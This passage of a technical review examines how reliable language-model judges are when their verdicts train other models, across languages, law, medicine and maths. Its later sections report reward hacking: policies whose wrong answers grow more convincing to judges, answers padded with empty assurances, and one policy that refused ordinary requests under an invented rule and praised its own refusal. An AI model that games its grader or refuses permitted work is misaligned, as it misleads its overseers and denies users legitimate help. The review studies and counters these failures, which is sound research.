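|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

When a judge chooses between two answers, a κ of 0.30 corresponds to choosing correctly about 65% of the time, and a κ of 0.83 to about 92%. GPT-4o therefore preferred the wrong answer in about a third of the pairs on questions it could not answer, and DPO training on those preferences would teach the policy the wrong answers.

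Questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder, so their answers might be difficult for anyone to grade. But the judges graded the same answers much better when they had the human-written solution. This suggests that they mainly lacked the solution, not the ability to compare an answer with it. The analysts had used that solution too, so an undetected error in it would raise agreement between the judges and analysts without making the verdicts right. The researchers reduced this risk by having each new solution verified at least twice.

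Writing its own reference answer first helped a judge only on questions it could already answer. On the others, agreement fell for four of the five judges and did not improve for the fifth. Most of these falls are within the margin of error, but they fit the idea that a judge that writes a wrong reference then rejects answers that differ from it. A developer who looks only at average agreement could miss these falls, because gains on the questions the judge can answer raise the average.

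Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in experiments in three languages that judges accepted too many wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human annotations of a subset generally supported the changes.

When most answers are wrong, a judge that accepts even a moderate share of the wrong ones will produce an accepted set with many errors. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two open-weight judges on 755 questions about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. The six systems that answered the questions were right only 20.4% of the time. Without the answer key, neither judge could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With the key, the larger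 judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Those rates imply that about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. If the systems had been right 80% of the time and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, only 3% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

### Languages with little text

Researchers often check a judge in English and then use it in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or known labels in at least one language, but some checked only a few of the languages they covered. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight of the 33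 papers made no comparison with people or known labels, and three of those eight used their judges in languages with little training data.

The survey also collects direct evidence that reliability varies by language. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that the judge agreed less with people when it scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Fu and Liu (2025) measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two sets of ratings) of about 0.3. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to texts that people disagreed about, most of all in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script.

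*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared language-model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and found that the judges' reliability varied by criterion. The rank correlation between their rankings and the speakers' was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but only 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir itself, which was not significantly different from zero. On correctness, the judges ranked a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to write Bashkir that its speakers like less.

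The judges' average scores for the different models also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers. A narrow range does no harm in DPO, which uses only which of two responses scored higher, but rescaling the scores can't correct the order if the judge ranked the wrong response higher.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge of early-grade literacy, found higher agreement among its three judges on short answers in Kiswahili (κ of 0.94 to 0.97) than in English (0.77 to 0.90). These figures do not necessarily contradict the results above, because judges who share an error can agree on a wrong verdict. Short answers also leave less room for disagreement about style and usage than the free text in the Bashkir study.

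### Law and medicine

In law, a judge model can do well if it has the official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement between a judge model and human raters grading GPT-4o's answers about statutes. The reported counts imply that the judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones, sometimes because a correct answer was less specific than the judge required. For training, rejecting correct answers is better than accepting wrong ones, because it discards good examples instead of adding bad ones.

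Exams that require extended legal reasoning are harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that a language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'.

Experts can disagree with one another by even more. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar examination that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, while three language models gave it between 5.5 and 6. The models came close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a mark near it. All three models noted the missing provision but still classed the reasoning as acceptable, so they needed a rule on how much to deduct for the omission. This is only one essay, but it shows why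 a developer should compare a judge with individual experts as well as with their average.

HealthBench includes physicians' decisions on whether answers to medical questions meet specific criteria. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* uses these decisions to compare graders by macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" equally and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, Kimi K2 0.693 and Qwen3-32B 0.670. The graders that agreed less with physicians also gave higher marks. For the same answers by Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 0.147, Kimi K2 gave 0.250 and Qwen3-32B gave 0.288. Self-preference may account for part of Qwen3-32B's average, but it can't explain why Kimi K2 also gave higher marks than GPT-4.1.

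A judge's good results on general medicine are weak evidence that it can assess answers about rare diseases. Badhe and colleagues cite a study, MIMIC-RD, in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant signs. A judge with the same weakness would have trouble recognising a correct diagnosis.

### Effects on the trained model

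The same HealthBench study provides direct and encouraging evidence from training. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the benchmark's easier conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them itself against criteria written by physicians, about 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 graded its answers to 1,000 harder conversations, where its average score rose from 0.147 to 0.500. The score reached 0.446 when a fixed copy of the original model was the grader in training. The model being trained did not get worse at grading.

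An outside model, GPT-4.1, measured this improvement, so the result does not rest only on the policy's grading of its own answers. But GPT-4.1 used the same kind of rubrics as in training, and its agreement with physicians was far from perfect. The answers also grew until they reached the maximum length, and became less concise and less readable.

Physicians supplied much of the relevant knowledge in the criteria, so the experiment does not show that a model can teach itself medicine. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge that lacked the facts and had no such help. They had a system revise its answers in response to the judge's feedback, without changing the system's parameters. In question answering, the judge saw the question but not the source material, and the system's revised answers were worse than its original ones.

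In their test of instruction following, the judge saw the answer but not the instruction, and the share of constraints that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the system to revise but gave no feedback, the share rose to 87%. An exact list of the violated constraints raised it to 90%. The damage grew with each round and depended mainly on whether the judge's complaints were correct, not on how many errors the judge found.

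Training on feedback can harm a model even when the feedback doesn't promote false statements. Badhe and colleagues point out that reward models are trained mostly on examples from common subjects. They argue that preference training can therefore make a model evasive on obscure questions, or lead it to replace specific details with generic text.

None of this measures how much accuracy a policy loses on rare facts when it trains on verdicts from a judge that lacks those facts. A direct test would train two copies of a policy on the same questions about rare facts, one using verdicts from a judge without sources and the other using verdicts from the same judge with sources. It would then compare the two copies on new questions with known answers, including some where the correct response is "I don't know."

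### Reference answers

In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, a correct reference answer increased agreement the most. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct worked about as well as answers that people wrote, so experts can check drafts, which usually takes less time than writing solutions from scratch. However, references that the judge wrote itself increased its self-preference.

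Checking the reference answers is essential. The researchers took 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 from MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as zero when it was 3. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected many correct answers. In some cases, a slightly wrong reference did more harm than an unrelated one or none at all.

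A judge may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with different names or terms, and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B dropped by 49 points, and the reasoning version by 14.

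Larger models were not reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor a prompt to reason step by step solved the problem. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. The researchers' replacements were false, so a judge that ignored them was in one sense right. The same behaviour becomes a fault when the reference is true but unfamiliar, for example when local law makes an exception to a rule that holds almost everywhere. The results for GPT-5 suggest that a strong recent judge can largely avoid this fault, but a developer who uses a small open-weight judge should test for it.

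References also help less on tasks with many acceptable answers. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Giving it only the reference worked no better than giving it neither. The judge probably counted harmless differences from the reference as errors.

### Source documents

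A judge needs the source text to check open-ended answers that should be based on it. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking statements against sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items not flagged, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more.

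When given only the most relevant 11% of each source document, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

The risk is that the search returns the wrong document. Giving the judge a plausible document of the same length that did not belong to the answer raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Simple retrieval finds the right text somewhat less often for rare facts, so this failure is more likely on the subjects where the judge most needs help. Before training, a developer should read what the search returns for a few dozen questions on each such subject.

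### Expert rubrics

A rubric gives the judge some of the knowledge it lacks. A judge that could not work out the right treatment may still check whether an answer mentions a particular drug. On HealthBench, training with the experts' rubrics also worked better than training on their ideal answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the ideal answers, without any reasoning, cut its score on the harder conversations from 0.199 to almost zero (both graded by Kimi K2). Training on artificial conversations and rubrics also improved the model, but less than training on the benchmark's own, because their quality was lower.

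Rubrics don't account for statements that their writers did not foresee. In the HealthBench training, the reward was the sum of the points for the criteria an answer met, divided by the total positive points. An answer that meets every positive criterion but adds an invented dosage keeps its full reward unless some criterion deducts points for the mistake. The same rule favours long answers, since extra material can meet another criterion and seldom loses points. An expert should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers in full and add criteria that deduct points for the errors in them.

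### Permission to abstain

A judge can avoid training the policy on a false verdict by declining to give one, but this works only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a family of decision models for European languages, found that how well confidence matched accuracy depended more on the task than on the language. On matching questions in 26 languages, the difference between confidence and accuracy varied between languages little more than would be expected by chance. The models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar.

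On Swiss court rulings, the largest model was right 78.7% of the time, slightly less than the 79.3% it would have scored by always answering no. Only 1.5% of the rulings were suitable for automatic decision. Across 11 sources of test data, the share that the models could handle automatically had a rank correlation of 0.98 with how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Abstention thus protects the policy from unreliable verdicts but leaves it little training data. If a judge gave verdicts on 1.5% of 1,000 legal prompts, only 15 would remain for training. Losing the other prompts also shifts the training mix towards subjects the judge handles well, so the developer should count abstentions by category and have experts decide some of those cases.

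### A test for one subject

The following test shows whether a judge is good enough for a particular subject and which aid it needs.

1. **Have the judge answer the questions.** Use questions with known answers from that subject alone, and record which ones the judge gets right without help.

2. **Have it grade the policy's answers.** Calculate the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts, separately for the questions it could and could not answer. Include some answers that repeat a widespread mistake, because a judge may reject random errors and still accept that one.

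3. **Add answers that should get a known score.** *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law examinations, does this for every case. Its judges also grade the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives a high mark to the solution of another case is rewarding legal style.

4. **In a language with little text, ask native speakers.** Have them rate the same answers on each criterion, and leave out of the reward any criterion on which the judge does not follow their order.

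5. **Repeat the grading with each aid.** Try a reference answer, a source document and a rubric, and compare the error rates on the questions that the judge could not answer.

The false-positive rate that a developer can tolerate depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy's accuracy is $p$, the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers, and at most a share $q$ of the accepted answers may be wrong, then the false-positive rate $f$ must satisfy

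$$f\le\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p\,t}{1-p}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and the developer allows 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. The judge can then accept up to 36% of the wrong answers on a familiar subject where the policy is right 80% of the time, but only 2% on an obscure one where the policy is right 20% of the time. Confirming such a low rate requires testing the judge on several hundred wrong answers, so for subjects with very little training data it may be cheaper to have experts check the training answers directly.

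## Training a model against its own judge

Tests on a fixed set of answers show how often a judge errs on the answers the policy gives now, but training changes those answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer $y$ as a sum of three parts:

$$s(y)=q(y)+b(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $q(y)$ is the answer's true quality, $b(y)$ is the judge's bias towards it and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Even if the judge never changes, the average of $b(y)$ can rise, because the policy learns to give answers with a large $b(y)$. Suppose a judge adds one point to any answer that includes a statement that it is correct. If 5% of the policy's answers include one, the bias adds 0.05 points to the average score. If training raises that share to 90%, the same bias adds 0.9 points. Researchers call this reward hacking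 when the policy doesn't also get better at the task.

### Selection without training

A judge's bias can grow even in self-refinement, which changes no parameters. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six language models refine their own translations for up to ten rounds. The model also scored each version, and a rewrite replaced the previous version only if it scored higher. The researchers defined bias as the average difference between the model's score $\hat{s}_i$ and the true score $s_i$:

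$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{s}_i-s_i)$$

A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The table shows the results for translation from Yoruba, a West African language, into English, treating human scores as the true scores.

| Model | Human score, before → after ten rounds | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
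| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

GPT-4 rated its final translations as nearly free of errors, although the human scores had not improved. In one example, the source described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote that four rats without diabetes "have developed diabetes". It then rewrote the translation twice, changing only the phrasing and keeping the mistake. GPT-4's score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

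The human sample is small, with one graduate student scoring 50 examples for each model and no second annotator to check the scores. Gemini's starting scores in the table also imply a bias of 8.4, not the reported 9.62. However, an automatic comparison with reference translations, covering 100 sentences in each of four language pairs, showed the same pattern. The rewriting did make the translations more fluent, according to a separate automatic measure, but it did not make them more accurate.

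The rule for accepting rewrites explains part of the growth, because it never let the model's own score fall. Random noise in the scores can have a similar effect. If all answers are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of four scores will overstate quality by about 1.0 on average, and the highest of 32 by about 2.1. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B pick the best of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Some of that increase would have occurred even if the judge had no systematic preference. A developer can measure how much inflation comes from noise by having the judge score the chosen answers again. That inflation disappears in the second scoring, and whatever remains is a preference that training could reinforce.

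More accurate feedback stopped the growth. The researchers replaced the model's criticism with feedback from a separate system that had access to the reference translation. This system marked the location and severity of the errors but did not provide corrections. All three models in the table then improved over successive rounds, so they could fix errors that their own feedback had missed.

### The judge–truth gap in training

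In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy on the same kind of judgement. Qwen3-4B answered school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers without a reference answer. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training questions four times, and DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

To find out whether the policy was improving, Zhou used a program to check its final answers to 1,319 separate questions against the known answers. The judge had no access to the known answers and training never used them, so the policy could not learn to satisfy the check.

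The judge's acceptance rate $a$ follows from the policy's accuracy $p$, the judge's true-positive rate $t$ (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its false-positive rate $f$. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

$$a=p\,t+(1-p)\,f$$

Before training, $p$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651. The formula gives $0.209\times0.964+0.791\times0.651=0.716$, which matches the measured rate. The judge accepted 72% of the answers, and only 28% of those were correct. Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

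$$a-p=(1-p)\,f-p\,(1-t)$$

Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and correct answers that it rejects narrow it. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean the judge is accurate. If the policy is right half the time and the judge misjudges 30% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, the two kinds of error cancel.

After two rounds, the acceptance rate had risen to 93.8%, while accuracy was 20.2%. The gap between them had grown from 51 points to 74, averaged over three runs. In the run for which Zhou gives detailed rates, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers. Only about 21% of the answers it accepted were correct, barely higher than the share among all answers, so its verdicts had become almost useless for choosing training data.

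After training, the policy made about as many mistakes as before, but the judge accepted more of them. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly presented but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than those it had accepted before training, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou ran a control with the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers. The gap changed by less than 1 point, compared with a 14-point rise in acceptance under the judge's reward. But accuracy in the control rose by only 3 points, so this short training taught the policy little even with perfect rewards. The experiment is good evidence that self-judging can inflate scores, but much weaker evidence that it cannot improve accuracy.

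### Wrong answers that deceive other judges

If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge would still catch its mistakes. Zhou had four other models grade the policy's answers before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
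| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only the first had supplied the reward. Llama became nearly as poor as the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones, even though its increase looks modest, because it also accepted fewer correct answers than before.

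Requiring all three families to agree helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In that case, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training ($0.906\times0.918\times0.568$). Together they accepted 55%, barely less than Llama did alone. Averaged over three runs, the figure was 65%.

Zhou explains this by assuming that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same 12.5% of wrong answers. Here all three accept 26%, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers ($0.8^3=0.512$ of the plausible half and $0.2^3=0.008$ of the other). If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept 51%.

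The same reasoning applies to averages and majority votes. Under any rule where an extra approval never counts against an answer, making the answer more plausible to every judge cannot lower its chance of passing. This assumes that the judges all respond to plausibility. A judge that runs the code or looks up the fact could reject an answer however plausible it looks.

Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

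Other ways of combining judges may still be useful. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions with rubric scores from several models. A plain average of the scores did no better than the best individual judge. A method that gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any individual judge on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Like any panel, this one still passes errors that all its judges share.

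### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to work out the solution itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

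The rule works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes exactly the same mistake. If the judge reaches its answer independently and solves a share $s$ of the questions that the policy got wrong, then

$$f\le 1-s$$

The judge solved about 93% of the questions, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7% if it had solved them independently. Under the earlier instruction the rate was 71.9%, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's solution, an effect known as anchoring.

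The 1.2% figure comes from only 128 questions and means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the policy's answer, had false-positive rates of 1.2% and 1.0% on the full test set while accepting 97% of correct answers. Committing to an answer first also worked for a Llama-3.1-8B judge, whose false-positive rate fell to 3.5%.

Using the stricter version as the training reward prevented the inflation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

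These conditions favoured the remedy. The policy had to answer without reasoning at length and was right about a fifth of the time, while the same model solved 93% of the questions as a judge. In ordinary training the policy can reason too, so the judge is more likely to fail on the questions the policy gets wrong. If the judge solves only 20% of those questions, the remedy guarantees only a false-positive rate of at most 80%. The actual rate might be much lower, since the judge's wrong answer may differ from the policy's, but a model judging itself is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

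Extra computation may also have contributed to the improvement. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the questions could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored answers directly had 256. Giving both judges the same token limit would show how much of the improvement came from independence.

Committing to its own solution before judging can make a judge's verdicts worse when it can't solve the task. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B and compared their verdicts with hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap between verdicts and test results from 38 points to 23 for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

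*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found the same weakness in a small experiment on repeatedly selecting candidate solutions. On one task, the judge's own solution was correct and the inflation vanished. On another, it was wrong, and in one of the two runs the candidates settled at a true score of 0.667, the same as the judge's own solution. The judge's scores looked excellent throughout. Before relying on this remedy, a developer should therefore test whether the judge can solve the questions the policy gets wrong.

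Committing first also requires a final answer that a program can compare, which essays and advice don't have. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but did not try this.

### How large the gap can become

The judge can't accept more than all of the answers, so the gap has a simple upper bound:

$$a-p\le 1-p$$

The bound is falsifiable, as Zhou claims, only if $p$ is the policy's accuracy before training. If $p$ is the current accuracy, the bound only restates that the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. Using the accuracy before training assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate. The table compares this prediction with the gaps after training.

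| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest gap predicted | Gap measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The gap was largest where Zhou had deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy by suppressing its reasoning. A policy that reasons normally has much less room for inflation on easy mathematics. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers. The gap there was small because there were few wrong answers to accept, so it does not show that the judge was reliable.

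The gap can be much larger on a subject where the policy is usually wrong. If 5% of the prompts concern such a subject and the policy answers 20% of them correctly, the gap there could reach 80 points while adding only 4 points to the overall gap.

Testing the judge before training gives limited warning. Zhou proposes ranking settings by the starting false-positive rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers, $f(1-p)$. The ranking works for broad differences, such as those between high and low accuracy, but not among the four sizes of Qwen3. The 8B model had the lowest risk score, 0.30, but the second-largest gap. Its judge was the strictest at first, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but the most lenient on the trained policy's answers, accepting 93%.

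The result also varies between runs. In the repetition with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points and its false-positive rate from 54% to 75–82%, with no gain in accuracy. The other two runs, which differed only in their random seed, showed neither increase. If this failure rate is typical, a developer who tries the procedure once has a 40% chance of seeing no problem.

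### Runs in which self-judging helped

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a similar method on the same GSM8K mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as its own judge, asking it "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Before the method failed, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a comparison run that used the true answers.

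The policy in this experiment wrote out its reasoning, which gave the judge steps to check and the policy a way to find correct answers. Better formatting probably accounts for some of the 60-point rise, both in this run and in the one with true answers, as in Chen and colleagues' algebra experiment.

When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy filled its answers with empty assurances, such as claims that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. The bound on the gap also fails as a prediction in this run, because it limits the gap to 10 points at 90% accuracy but loosens again as accuracy falls.

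A few known answers largely prevented the collapse. Accuracy remained stable when Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%. They suggest that these cases anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The known answers also directly reduce the reward for empty assurances, since a judge that sees the correct answer can reject a wrong one even when it comes with assurances.

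The wording of the judge's prompt can determine whether self-judging works. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A fixed copy of the model judged the answers under one of four prompts. The model being trained learned to exploit three of them. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers. The researchers found that prompt by repeatedly testing for false positives, which they could do only because they had a program to check which answers were correct.

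Self-judging also helped on integrals from a university competition, where the policy reached 43%, which the paper reports as an 8% improvement. The exam has only 20 problems, so if that means percentage points, the gain is less than two problems. With GPT-4o as the judge, a different 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. So a judge does not need to be better than the policy at solving a task if it can check answers another way. One can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding the integral. Zhou's judges apparently did not use such shortcuts when given a finished answer to a word problem.

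### Training on open-ended tasks

Few open-ended tasks have known answers, so researchers usually measure reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those models as judges to train three policies on general user requests.

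With judges that scored answers immediately, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Judges with up to 14 billion parameters delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b solved the problem.

Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to succeed, because the policies trained with them kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The policy still scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judged, and beat Gemini 2.5. A stronger judge from another family therefore does not always detect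 the problem, so someone has to read the answers.

Agreement with the standard before training did not predict which judges would fail. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.897 against 0.893), yet only the first led to falling scores.

The damage also varies by field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies on rubric scores. In medical consultation, coverage of the required content rose by 5 points while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. Judges from two families preferred the untrained model even when they saw no rubric. But in dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained one. A judge from the same family as the training judge also detected the medical decline but rated it as smaller, so a judge from a different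 family is the better choice for this comparison.

### Which weakness the policy finds

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested whether this predicts what a policy will exploit. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, such as stray symbols or stock phrases, and defined the exposure of each as

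$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{rate at which the policy produces it}\times\text{rate at which the judge accepts it}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers sampled per training step, 256 in their runs. Suppose the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time, but the policy produces it in only 0.1% of answers. Its exposure is 0.23 rewarded answers per step. Another kind that the judge accepts 30% of the time and the policy produces 3% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit it first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

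In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy always began with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure. That kind also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. The judges in this study had reference answers and were still exploited, so giving a judge the correct answer does not remove every weakness.

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. When the judge accepts a worthless answer to a hard question, that answer is often the only one to earn a reward. Its reward is therefore further above the prompt's average than it would be on an easy question, so the update strengthens it more. This fits Zhou's finding that inflation is greatest where accuracy is low.

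The researchers made exploitation more likely by adding examples of these worthless answers to the policy's fine-tuning data, because the original policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Policies fine-tuned without those examples did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Ordinary mistakes are a greater concern in practice, because a policy that is right 20% of the time makes them in most of its answers.

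### Running a hidden check

A developer can run the same kind of check on any task that has some questions with known answers.

1. Set aside at least 500 questions, including enough from each subject on which the policy is weak. Keep them out of the training prompts, and keep their answers out of the judge's prompt. At an accuracy of 20%, 500 questions give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

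2. Before training and at regular intervals during it, have the policy answer these questions. Grade the answers with the training judge, using exactly the same prompt and settings as in training.

3. Calculate $p$, $t$, $f$ and $a$ each time, for each subject as well as overall. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a gain in accuracy of $\Delta p$ raises the acceptance rate by only $(t-f)\,\Delta p$. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.4$, for example, a real gain of 20 points adds 10 points to the acceptance rate. An acceptance rate that rises faster than accuracy is therefore a warning sign.

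4. If $f$ rises, compare it on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. As a policy improves, the questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder to judge, which can raise $f$ without any exploitation. A rise on the same questions means that the policy's mistakes have become more convincing.

5. Read some of the highest-scoring answers at each interval, and repeat the training with a different random seed before relying on a good result.

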